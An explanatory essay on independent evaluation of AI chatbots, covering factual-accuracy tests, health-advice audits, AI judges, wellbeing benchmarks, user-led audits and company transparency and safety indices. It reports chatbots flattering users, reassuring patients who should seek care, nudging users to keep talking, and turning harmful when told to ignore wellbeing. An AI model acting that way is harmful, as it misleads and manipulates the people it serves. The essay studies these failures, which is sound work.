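The summary of findings refers to "several models" or "one model" without naming them, so anyone choosing between chatbots needs the analysis in the appendix. Full Fact also publishes its questions and benchmark answers there, so readers can challenge the answer key. This is important because the same organisation wrote the key and scored the replies.

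Daily questioning is the design's main strength. A chatbot that is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday would get a perfect score if tested only on Monday. But a consistent chatbot can still be wrong every day. A good one should also change its answer when the law changes, so scorers have to distinguish random changes from corrections.

The main limit is the number of questions. Asking 22 questions on 70 days gives 1,540 answers per chatbot, but answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of times the tester repeats each question and ρ is the correlation between its answers. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 35.5, and the 1,540 answers would give about as precise an estimate of the overall error rate as one answer to each of 43 different questions. Ten weeks is long enough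 to find unstable answers, but Full Fact would get a more precise score by adding questions than by adding weeks.

The Open Data Institute (ODI), by contrast, generated more than 22,000 pairs of questions and answers from the British government's website and used them to test 11 models. The large set covers far more of what citizens might ask, and it revealed high variance in the models' performance. But software wrote the questions, and any mistake on an outdated government page would end up in the answer key. A charity could combine the methods by drawing a new random sample from the large set each week and checking it by hand.

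### Five barriers to testing health advice

The protocol is harder to follow when the claim concerns how a chatbot treats different people. Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Black Box*, tried to find out whether consumer chatbots give different health advice to different users, and whether they become sycophantic. They invented patients who differed in location, browsing context, beliefs and social circumstances. They also turned questionnaires about vaccination and reproductive attitudes into multi-turn conversations. The paper describes five barriers that prevented a reliable evaluation, and it reports no rate of sycophancy for any product.

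| Barrier | What a tester can do alone | What needs the company's help |
|---|---|---|
| Question design | Write longer conversations with clinicians and patients | Learning how customers' conversations usually develop |
| Unknown personalisation | Compare groups of matched accounts | Learning which signals affect the answers |
| Access | Test a few hundred conversations by hand | Automating tests of the consumer product on a large scale |
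| Scoring | Have clinicians and patients judge tone and omissions as well as facts | Nothing essential |
| Unannounced updates | Date every answer and repeat a fixed set of questions | Identifying versions and learning what changed |

Single factual questions were a poor test of sycophancy because chatbots often gave stable, standard answers on common medical topics. Sycophancy may appear only when the user pushes back. Gorijavolu and colleagues suggest testing chatbots with conversations in which a patient repeatedly plays down chest pain or a parent wants approval for refusing a vaccine. Before starting, the tester and a clinician can agree on the point by which the chatbot should advise the patient to get help.

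Personalisation caused a more serious problem because the interfaces don't disclose whether answers depend on a user's internet address, cookies, past conversations, device or subscription, and a tester can't always reset an account to a clean state. Gorijavolu and colleagues conclude that researchers therefore can't distinguish meaningful personalisation from random variation.

A tester can check whether a patient's history affects a product's advice. The tester could open 40 identical accounts, randomly give half of them one patient's history and half another's, and then ask them all the same questions. Comparing accounts with the same history shows how much answers vary by chance. If the two groups differ by clearly more than that, the history affected the advice. To learn which detail of the history was responsible, or whether a filter or the model reacted to it, the tester would need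 the company to disclose how its product works.

Companies use rate limits, checks for automated software and terms of service to restrict large tests of their websites by outsiders. If each of the 40 accounts has ten conversations of ten minutes, the work takes about 67 hours by hand, which a small charity could manage. But by the rule of three, even 400 independent conversations without a dangerous answer would show only that the rate of dangerous answers is below about 0.75%, so a company with millions of users could still be giving dangerous advice to many of them.

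Silent updates can make a result obsolete. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained of excessive flattery, so tests a few weeks apart could have reached different conclusions about a product with the same name. Updates can change results even when testers use an API. Proof News had to repeat its bribery question because Anthropic updated Claude's API while the reporter was working on the story, and the new version recommended against taking the bribe.

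A tester can detect many such changes by asking the same 20 or so questions every day. If the error rate rises from 10% to 25% and stays there, the tester should report the results from before and after the rise separately. The daily results show when behaviour changed, but not whether the model, the search system or a filter caused it. Gorijavolu and colleagues want companies to publish stable version identifiers and useful change logs, and to disclose which categories of user data can affect health answers. Companies could do both without revealing their algorithms. The paper also proposes continued monitoring after release, as regulators can require for medical devices.

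The paper concludes that no reliable independent framework exists for testing these chatbots in ordinary use. This is true for personalised advice on a large scale, but simpler tests are still worth running. A parent deciding whether to trust a chatbot would benefit from knowing that it dismissed chest pain in 30 of 100 conversations from new accounts, even if nobody knows how it would treat someone who had been a customer for two years.

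### Human raters and AI judges

Human scoring is slow, and people differ in how strict they are. In a 2025 test organised by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from public broadcasters reviewed four AI assistants' answers about the news. The German broadcaster DW reported that almost half the answers had at least one significant problem. DW's own journalists found significant problems in 53% of the answers to their questions. DW's questions may have been harder, or its reviewers may have been stricter. Organisers can separate these explanations by having every team score one shared set of answers as well as its own.

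To use an AI judge, the tester gives a language model the question, the answer and the scoring rules, and the model returns a verdict. It can read thousands of conversations in the time a person takes to read a few, and it doesn't get tired.

An AI judge may share the faults of the system it scores. Developers train many chatbots partly on people's approval of their answers, which can teach them to favor polished and agreeable replies. If a chatbot reassures a patient who should see a doctor, a judge with similar training may rate the reply as kind and well written. Gorijavolu and colleagues warn of this risk in health tests. The judge may also have learned the same outdated facts, and so would mark an old benefit rate as correct. Testing more conversations doesn't correct such errors, because the judge makes them every time.

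Human raters can be biased too. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated flattering replies as higher in quality. Both human and AI raters should therefore answer specific questions, such as "Did the reply advise the patient to get medical help?", instead of rating overall quality. AI raters should also have the answer key.

Testers usually check an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with experts'. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, for example, presents a news test whose AI judges reached 86% agreement with the experts' consensus. In this test, about 9% of ChatGPT's answers contained at least one factual error, compared with 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. Claude had the best average score for source quality, so good citations don't guarantee accurate answers. Errors per claim would be a useful second figure, since some chatbots give longer answers than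 others.

Even a judge that usually agrees with experts can distort a comparison, especially when faults are rare. Let *r* be the true share of faulty answers, *s* the share of faulty answers that the judge catches, and *f* the share of sound answers that it wrongly flags. Then

measured rate = *sr* + *f*(1 − *r*)

If a hypothetical judge correctly classifies 86% of faulty answers and 86% of sound ones, *s* is 0.86 and *f* is 0.14. A product with a true fault rate of 5% would have a measured rate of 17.6%, and one with a true rate of 10% would have a measured rate of 21.2%. The second product's true rate is twice the first's, but its measured rate is only about a fifth higher.

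If experts have measured *s* and *f*, the tester can calculate the true rate as (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). But this correction fails if the judge treats products differently. Suppose the judge comes from the same company as the second product and misses half of that product's faults. The second product's measured rate would then also be 17.6%, and the two products would appear equally good. The tester therefore needs a sample of human verdicts for every product, and should avoid using a judge to score products from the company that made it.

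### Testing claims about wellbeing

Wellbeing tests need long conversations, so they often depend on AI judges. One of the largest is ImpactBench, which researchers at MIT and several other universities describe in MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. It has 460 metrics for helpful behaviour and 349 for harmful behaviour. Each metric has six scenarios, half with a teenage user and half with an adult, so testing ten models produces 48,540 conversations. Reading them at ten minutes each would take one person about four years of full-time work.

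In each conversation, a language model plays a user with a hidden goal, such as getting the chatbot to write a student's essay. The simulated user has to raise certain points at fixed turns so that every chatbot faces the same critical moments, but otherwise it responds freely. Another model then judges whether the behaviour being tested occurred.

The ten models passed 68.7% of the tests for desired behaviour but only 53.1% of the tests for avoiding harmful behaviour. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour in 16.3% of tests and often failed by doing the student's thinking. In emotional conversations, they avoided encouraging the user to keep talking in only 1.7% of tests.

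The 98.3% figure comes from stress tests, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots do this in ordinary emotional conversations. Experts thought 70.9% of the sampled conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model. Reasonable people may also disagree about whether "Do you want to talk more about it?" is manipulative or simply polite.

MIT Media Lab provides more evidence about its judge than many benchmarks do. The judge agreed with the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of cases (kappa 0.667). But the experts often disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two raters, ranged from 0.121 to 0.538 across metrics. On the metrics with the lowest agreement, we can't reliably say whether the judge is right, because the experts haven't settled what the behaviour is. The developers say that several definitions are still under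 review and that the results describe model configurations, not complete products.

The non-profit Building Humane Technology tested how easily instructions can change such behaviour. According to its event page, *Can AI Be Humane?*, its HumaneBench benchmark tested 14 models on 800 scenarios. In one, a teenager asks whether to skip meals to lose weight. ForkLog and Built In report that the benchmark scores replies from −1 to 1 on eight principles, including respect for users' attention and long-term wellbeing. The models scored above 0.5 by default, and instructions to follow humane principles raised scores by an average of 17%.

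Instructions to disregard wellbeing had a larger effect. ContentGrip's *Do your AI tools protect users?* gives the number of models as 15 and reports that 67% of them became actively harmful. GPT-5.1 had the highest score for long-term wellbeing, 0.99, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.89. The benchmark's three AI judges were these two models and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing* reports that the benchmark's makers also scored some answers by hand. This reduces the risk that models favoured their own answers, and the makers could check for it directly by recalculating each model's score without its own verdicts.

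A company can build a companion app on a model with a high ethics score and then instruct the model to keep users talking for as long as possible. Customers can't see those instructions, but a tester can give the app the same scenarios used to test the model and compare the replies.

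## Organising users to test products

The tests described so far depend on a tester thinking of the right question. Ordinary users send products requests that no tester would have thought of, and some of them recognise a fault because it concerns their own lives. Shen and colleagues' *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) named this activity, in which users notice harmful behaviour while using a system, discuss it and try to work out its cause. The paper reviews 15 cases and argues that formal audits have major blind spots, because some problems surface only in everyday use.

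### How Twitter's users exposed a biased feature

Twitter used to crop photos automatically for previews, using software that predicted where people would look first and positioned the crop around that point. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* says the company tested the software for bias before launch, using pictures that combined two faces from different demographic groups, but should have published its method. In September 2020, users began posting photos of two people with different skin tones, and complained that the preview showed the lighter-skinned person. Others complained that the software cropped photos of women to show their bodies instead of their heads.

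One user pointed out that single examples couldn't establish a systematic disparity, and another ran 92 trials with a standard set of face photos (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, *Image Cropping on Twitter*, 2021). In those trials, the software favoured Black faces. The photos had plain white backgrounds, and Yee and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, suspect that the software favoured high contrast, which would help dark skin on a white background and light skin on a dark one. With only 92 trials, the experiment also had a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

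Twitter's researchers then ran a much larger test. They took photos of celebrities from four groups, picked one at random from each of two groups, joined them side by side and recorded which person the software chose. They did this 10,000 times for each of the six possible pairings. Software with no preference would choose each group half the time. Twitter's software chose women over men in about 58% of trials and white people over Black people in about 54%, calculated from the differences reported in the BBC's *Twitter finds racial bias in image-cropping AI*. It chose white women over Black women in 57% of trials and white men over Black men in 52%. Because the trials reused the same 2,788 photos, only 213 of them of white women, the margin of error of one percentage point applies to this collection and not to every photo on Twitter.

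The complaint about women's bodies had less support. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photos of each sex, chosen because they were likely to show more than a head. At most three crops per sex missed the head, and those centred on things like the number on a sports jersey. The sample is too small to rule out a rare problem, but it gives no evidence of a general pattern.

Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) acknowledges that users' feedback led to the new analysis. Yee and colleagues recommended dropping this kind of cropping, partly because equal rates would still have left users with no say in how their photos appeared. Users had made the same complaint, which none of the fairness metrics measured.

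### What users know that experts don't

Users have personal knowledge that testers may lack. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which disabled people reviewed AI-generated images and noticed that the images mostly showed disabled people in wheelchairs, and as sad, lonely and inactive. Someone checking only whether the images were realistic could easily have approved them.

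Users also build on one another's discoveries, as they did with the Twitter photos. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes research into how users, alone and in groups, find harmful behaviour that expert audits miss.

More direct evidence comes from IndieLabel, a tool that lets people without technical training audit Perspective, the toxicity classifier behind some of the benchmarks discussed earlier. Users label a small set of comments, and the tool predicts how they would label the rest, so they can look for patterns in where they disagree with the classifier. According to Stanford HAI, users found the problems that experts already knew about and some that nobody had flagged.

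### Four ways to collect evidence from users

| Method | What users do | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous complaints | Post or report a fault when they meet one | Finding problems nobody expected | Nobody knows how many people met the fault and said nothing |
| Organised audits | Search for faults with instructions and a reporting form | Covering chosen topics and getting usable reports | People search where the instructions point |
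| Donated conversation logs | Export past conversations and give them to researchers | Seeing real use over months | Donors differ from other users, and logs contain private details |
| Crowdsourced comparisons | Judge several products' responses to the same prompt | Comparing products on many prompts | People may prefer the less ethical answer |

More than 2,000 hackers, students and researchers attacked chatbots from several companies in an organised audit at the hacking conference DEF CON, according to *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026). Such an audit shows what determined people can make a product do, rather than what it does to ordinary customers.

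Data donation, in which users share their past conversations with reviewers, comes closer to ordinary use. Several chatbots let users download their history, and European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. Reviewers can see from the logs how real conversations develop, which outside testers of health chatbots otherwise have to guess. They can also calculate how often faults occur. If 300 donors give 60,000 conversations and reviewers find a serious fault in 120, the rate is 2 per 1,000 among those conversations. But donors may delete embarrassing conversations first, and the faults could be concentrated in those.

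Crowdsourced comparisons, like other human ratings, need a specific question, such as "Which answer tells the user about the risk?" If users simply vote for the answer they prefer, they could reward flattery.

### How WeAudit organises an audit

Deng and colleagues built WeAudit, a website where users look for harmful stereotypes and other faults in AI-generated images. Before building it, they interviewed seven people who evaluate AI products for companies and watched 11 members of the public try to find faults. Users work through six steps and can go back to an earlier one at any time.

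1. **Explore.** The user tries out prompts. The site offers examples from earlier expert audits and shows which topics other users have neglected.
2. **Inspect.** The user examines the images, usually by comparing the results of two prompts side by side.
3. **Reflect.** The user considers whom the images could harm, drawing on personal experience.
4. **Report.** A form asks what the user saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like without the problem. The user can also say whether the report concerns their own identity.
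5. **Discuss.** Other users comment on the report in a forum.
6. **Verify.** Other people judge whether the report is clear and whether they understand why its writer finds the images harmful.

The researchers tested it with 45 students at an American university, who audited the image generator Stable Diffusion. The students spent 40 minutes searching and could then use the forum for three weeks. They wrote 164 reports, and 17 of them posted 62 comments. One student found nothing wrong with pictures of "Pakistani people" until a comparison with "Indian people" showed that the Pakistani images were of much lower quality. About three-quarters of the reports involved this kind of comparison.

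Ten industry practitioners then reviewed the results. Several found explanations of why the images could be harmful, and to whom, more informative than users' preferences alone. Several also said that other users' surprise would help them decide which faults to fix first. Deng and colleagues point out that setting priorities this way may serve a company's wish to avoid bad publicity more than it serves the people harmed. The study didn't track whether any report led to a product change, so the practitioners were only imagining how they would use the reports.

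The audit didn't cover all harms evenly. Race and gender made up 69% of the tags for affected groups, and some combinations, such as disability and education, appeared in no report. Students who viewed more of the expert examples filed more reports per prompt, but they often submitted slight variations on those examples. The study had no comparison group working without WeAudit, so it can't show how many of the faults the students would have found anyway.

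The 84 online workers who verified the reports agreed, on average 80% of the time, that they could understand the complaint. They didn't generate new images to see whether the fault recurred, so a tester still has to find out whether the product regularly behaves as a verified report describes. In a few cases, most of the workers couldn't see a harm that the whole research team understood, perhaps because few of the workers came from the group concerned.

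### Dividing the work between people and AI

In the September 2026 study, Park and colleagues added AI assistance to a similar process. One AI agent suggested prompts, another flagged possible failures and a third drafted the report, while a person made the final decisions. In February 2026, 71 students tested a shopping assistant for 12 minutes with this help and 12 minutes without it, in varying order.

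| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of each person's attempts that exposed a failure | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful attempts, all students together | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Average number of different strategies per person | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Attempts rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

Thirty students did better with AI suggestions, six did worse, and the other 35 found no failures with or without them. The average student tried more strategies with the suggestions, but the group as a whole had already tried every strategy without them. A charity with a handful of volunteers might therefore gain more from AI suggestions than one with hundreds.

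The success rates are less certain than they look, because the students decided what counted as a failure, and in the assisted condition they saw an AI's opinion first. The AI flagged 275 of the 310 assisted attempts, although the students counted only 51 as successful. When it flagged an attempt, they chose the same failure category 96% of the time. They also submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. Some of the increase may therefore come from students accepting the AI's standards. Park and colleagues suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which condition they came from.

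The study supports using AI to suggest tests, with some caution, since six students said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking. It gives less support for showing people an AI's verdict before they have formed their own. An organiser could ask volunteers to record their judgment before seeing the AI's. Seeing it afterwards would still let them catch failures they had overlooked.

### Why complaints are not rates

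Suppose product X draws 40 complaints from 10 million users and product Y draws 20 from 1 million. X has twice as many complaints, but Y has five times as many per user: 20 per million against 4. Even this doesn't show that Y harms more people, because

complaints = users × share harmed × share of harmed users who complain

Suppose product X has 10 million users and receives 40 complaints of harm, while product Y has 1 million users and receives 20. If X's maker hides the complaint form, perhaps only one harmed user in 1,000 fills it in. If Y has a complaint button beside every answer, perhaps one in 100 presses it. X would then have harmed about 40,000 people, or 0.4% of its users, and Y about 2,000, or 0.2%. X would have harmed twice the share of its users despite receiving fewer complaints per user. Ranking products by complaints would also penalise companies that make complaining easy.

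Complaints are still useful if someone analyses them together for patterns. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) compares two American systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau uses its complaint database mainly to resolve individual cases, and the paper reports no known further enforcement or legislation that resulted from insights in the database. By contrast, officials continually monitor VAERS, the vaccine side-effect database, for signs of harm across the population. Most collections of AI incidents resemble the complaint database.

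In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) work out when users' reports can show that a product harms one group more than others. Suppose people over 65 are 10% of a chatbot's users but send 30% of the complaints. Per person, they complain about 3.9 times as often as everyone else (30/10 divided by 70/90). If both groups are equally likely to report a harm when they experience it, older users experience it about 3.9 times as often. If older users are up to twice as likely to report it, they still experience it at least 1.9 times as often.

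Reports arrive one by one, and repeating an ordinary statistical test after each one will eventually produce a false alarm. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which allow for repeated checking, and they correct for the number of groups examined. On data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, their method identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that the original discoveries took. The result depends on the assumption about reporting, which is easier to defend for two groups using the same form than for two products with different forms.

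### From complaints to a test

Testers should use complaints to form a hypothesis and then collect new evidence to test it. Suppose several users complain that a chatbot recommends lower-paid jobs to people who mention a disability. The tester writes 40 new careers questions, each in two versions that differ only in a sentence about the disability. Users posted the prompts in the complaints because they had gone wrong, so reusing those prompts would exaggerate the problem.

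Next, the tester recruits 400 volunteers and randomly assigns each a question and a version. The volunteers paste in the exact text and send back the full reply. People who can't see the version then score the replies. If 30 of 200 replies recommend lower-paid work when the question mentions a disability and 16 of 200 do so when it doesn't, the gap is 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 13. These are real rates because the tester counts every reply, including those nobody would have complained about.

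Volunteers are worth organising because they bring ordinary accounts, with histories and devices that a tester's new accounts lack. Random assignment makes the two groups of volunteers similar on average, even if they all signed up because they distrust the company, but it doesn't make them typical customers. The test therefore gives good evidence that the disability changed the advice these people received, and weaker evidence of how often the same happens among all users. To compare products, the tester can also assign them at random to volunteers who are willing to use any of them.

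### Harms that appear only over a long relationship

Even well-assigned single questions may miss harms that build up as an assistant adapts to one person. Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that most audits are based on three mistaken assumptions: that testers can specify a harm outside real use, that members of a demographic group experience it in the same way, and that it stays the same over time.

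One of Cha's examples is a user who enjoys getting recipes from their own culture but comes to feel that the assistant is stereotyping them. No single recommendation is offensive, and another user with the same background might welcome them all. A tester reading one conversation would probably find nothing wrong.

Cha argues that if companies rely on better personalisation to solve this, the work of teaching the assistant what each user dislikes will fall mainly on people whom the default serves badly. Users whose tastes match the default have little to correct, while others have to keep objecting without knowing whether it helps, and may have to reveal their religion, health or income to explain why. Those who refuse to disclose this keep getting answers designed for the majority, and those who agree may be stereotyped in a new way based on what they disclosed.

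The same objection applies to audits that ask marginalised users to find and explain harms. Cha proposes letting users flag a reply during a conversation and explain why only if they want to. Users could also adopt, change or reject other people's descriptions, so they wouldn't have to explain everything themselves. Cha doesn't want these flags treated as correct answers, and concedes that disagreement and change over time "resist clean measurement".

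Products are hard to compare when each user defines harm differently, because ten flags for one assistant and five for another may reflect only who was using them. But a comparison can be fair even if users disagree about harm. A tester could randomly assign 300 people to three assistants for eight weeks and count how many in each group flag at least one reply as demeaning. Each group would then be likely to include a similar mix of easily offended and tolerant people. If 20 of 100 users flagged one assistant and 10 of 100 flagged another, the difference would be just large enough to suggest that the assistants themselves differed.

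This design would miss small differences, and eight weeks may be too short. If only eight people in each group were disabled, the results would show almost nothing about disabled users as a group. Their accounts would still be worth publishing, but without a rate calculated from them. Cha's paper is an argument and doesn't measure how common these harms are, so it gives no reason to abandon standard tests. It also excludes slurs and open abuse, which nearly everyone agrees are harmful and which standard tests can compare well. For the ambiguous cases, a tester would do better to report users' experiences separately than to combine them with error rates in a single score.

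### Campaigns, consent and payment

Anyone can organise complaints, including a competitor or a political group. A sudden burst of identically worded reports from new accounts is suspicious, but discarding every coordinated report would be a mistake, because Twitter's users also coordinated and they were right about race. A tester can ask for the prompt and the full reply, count each person once, and publish the total with and without the suspicious reports. If only the follow-up test affects the product's score, a campaign can influence what the tester investigates but can't directly change the score.

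Consent is hardest for donated logs because they can include details about people who never agreed to share them, such as a spouse in a conversation about a divorce. Donors should be able to remove names and whole conversations on their own device before sending anything, and the researcher should record how many they removed. Donors also need to know who will read the logs, when the researcher will delete them, and that they can withdraw. People who search for harmful output may see disturbing material, and should be able to skip a topic without losing pay. Organisers must also warn them if the company might suspend their accounts or take legal action.

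Paying users for each report would encourage some to submit trivial faults and give others too little for careful work. WeAudit's users tried an average of five sets of prompts per report, and some who filed few reports wrote ones that practitioners considered especially valuable. Paying by the hour is fairer, although one practitioner worried about people who only pretend to search. A modest bonus for neglected topics could reduce the concentration of reports on race and gender. The cost needn't be prohibitive. At $20 an hour, a 90-minute session with 45 people, like WeAudit's, would cost $1,350, or about $8 for each of the 164 reports, before paying anyone to check them.

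## Combining results into an index, a grade or a label

By this stage, a tester may have error rates for several groups, a count of flattering replies, notes on a privacy policy and users' reports. Few buyers will read all of it, so organisations that compare AI companies usually reduce it to a score out of 100, a letter grade or a label. They have to decide what to include and how much each part counts, and these decisions can change which product ranks first.

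### Scoring documents and survey answers

Some properties, such as whether a company protects employees who report a danger, can't be judged from a product's outputs. Testers score these using the company's publications, journalists' findings, and the company's replies to inquiries. They usually break each property into narrow questions and decide in advance what counts as a sufficient answer.

A company's score depends a good deal on how the questions are worded. Almost any company could answer yes to "Do you have a privacy policy?" In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked more specifically whether developers disclose their rules for keeping and deleting data. OpenAI earned the point, but Anthropic didn't because it left unclear how a user's deletion request would affect the training data for current and future models.

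A company that publishes nothing about whistleblowers may have no policy, or a good one that it keeps internal, so missing information is hard to score. A questionnaire can fill such gaps, but outsiders can't check many of the answers. Written answers are still useful because they give employees, journalists and regulators specific statements to disprove.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

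Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. It scores the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Each of its 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question worth one point. In the 2025 index, 34 indicators covered what goes into a model, such as data, labour and energy, 30 covered the model and its release, and 36 covered how people use it and how the company handles problems afterwards.

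For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote reports on their own practices, and the team compiled reports on six others from public sources, using an AI agent as a second searcher. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found information that people had missed, and for an average of eight it missed information that they had found. It also returned irrelevant material, so people had to check its findings.

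Two team members then separately scored all 1,300 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 89.4% of them. If each awarded about 31% of the points, which was the average before the companies replied, they would agree 57% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa is therefore roughly 0.75, which is respectable for judgements of this kind.

The companies saw their scores and could correct or add to the evidence. Their replies raised the average score by 9.7 points and AI21 Labs' score by 19. This step corrects mistakes and makes new information public, but it favours companies that can spare staff to reply.

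| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
| Highest score | 54 (Meta) | 85 | 95 (IBM) |
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |
| Source of the evidence | Public documents | Companies' own reports | Own reports for seven companies, public documents for six |

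IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition. xAI and Midjourney came last in 2025 with 14 each. Scores differed most on what goes into a model, where IBM earned all 34 points and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Wan and colleagues infer that openness depends largely on each company's choices, since nothing in the market prevents a high score. Customers probably matter too. The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build on it and so have more reason to ask about its data.

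### What the fall from 58 to 40 means

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's own summary, lists the fall in the average score as its first finding: "Companies score worse this year." The average did fall by 17 points, but several things changed at once, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that companies disclosed that much less than before.

The average score fell mostly because the index covered a different set of companies. xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba and DeepSeek entered the index for the first time and averaged 21.5. The nine companies that were also in the 2024 index averaged about 49, only five or six points lower than the year before.

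The questions changed as well. The team kept nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. It also raised the standard. A developer could previously earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for. A company that published the same documents in both years could therefore lose points.

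The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Reports that the team had to write scored about half as much as companies' own, partly because some indicators cover facts that outsiders rarely find, such as an organisation chart. Refusing to cooperate is arguably a kind of secrecy, so it seems fair that it lowers a score, but it is different from withdrawing information that used to be public.

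Some companies withdrew information, and individual answers show this better than the averages do. In 2024, OpenAI named the provider of its computing power, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and the energy used in training. Neither company disclosed these facts in 2025.

When an index has to change its questions, its makers could ask both the old and new ones for a year. The old set would show how much companies had changed, and the new set would start the next series. This is more work, but without it readers can't tell whether scores changed because of the companies or because of the questions.

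### Disclosure and good conduct

A transparency score measures what a company discloses, not how well it behaves. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) explains that a company still earns the point if it discloses that it doesn't pay its workers a living wage. The researchers designed the index this way so that regulators and others could get the facts and judge the conduct themselves. A company that advertised its score as evidence of ethical behaviour would be misusing it.

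In 2023 EleutherAI, a group that develops open-source AI, argued that the index measured how well a company had documented a commercial product rather than how transparent it was. The critics had an interest in the matter, because they or their institutions had worked on BLOOM-Z, an open model that they thought had lost points unfairly. They calculated that releasing a model's training data and its weights (the numbers that training produces, which let others run and study the model) earned only 3 points in 100. A rich company could earn far more by hiring people to write something under every heading of the checklist.

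The 2025 edition addresses part of this objection. Vague descriptions earn no points, and an evaluation counts as reproducible only if the company publishes the code and prompts. However, open weights still earn a single point, and almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the sample answers the team sent out. A critic could fairly call that writing to the test, but it seems mostly harmless in IBM's case because the answers contain real information, such as an estimated cost of $10 million for one model. Only one other company, Writer, published such a figure.

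### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to grade conduct as well as disclosure. Its Summer 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks such as HELM Safety, and a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered.

Seven experts on AI and its governance, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the domain scores.

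| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
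| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety here means having a credible plan to control AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The current harms domain comes closest to testing products, since it includes benchmark results, privacy and known incidents. Someone choosing a chatbot for a teenager would learn more from that domain than from the overall grade. But the institute treats its benchmark scores as a floor and says its evidence probably understates the harm.

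Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, and the report gives the company a C in its tables and a C+ in its text. Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud by 0.01 points, a meaningless difference because both scores are based on a few people's opinions.

The reviewers were especially critical of changes to safety frameworks, the documents in which companies state which dangers would make them add safeguards or stop. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic, for example, had replaced its pledge with a promise to consider a pause, depending on its competitors. One reviewer thought these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". On the index's website, the Future of Life Institute quotes Russell as saying that companies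 now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

A company could reply that pausing alone would only give the lead to a less careful rival. This is a serious policy argument. But if every company's restraint depends on the others', none has to stop first, so a pledge that lapses when competitors ignore it is much less useful to anyone who relied on it.

### Expert judgement or a checklist

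A checklist would probably have missed the weakened pledges, because a company that weakens its safety framework can still meet an indicator that only requires a published framework with thresholds. Experts can notice when one changed sentence matters more than the rest of a long document. They can also consider a lawsuit or scandal that nobody expected when writing the indicators.

However, outsiders can't retrace the reviewers' reasoning, because the institute sets no fixed weights within a domain and keeps individual grades confidential. Anthropic's safety framework still got the best grade, a B-, and reviewers praised the detail of its definitions and thresholds. A reader can't tell how much the weakened pledge lowered that grade, or whether the reviewers agreed. An average of C could come from every reviewer choosing C or from a mixture of As and Fs. Publishing the range of grades in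 each domain would show which, without naming anyone.

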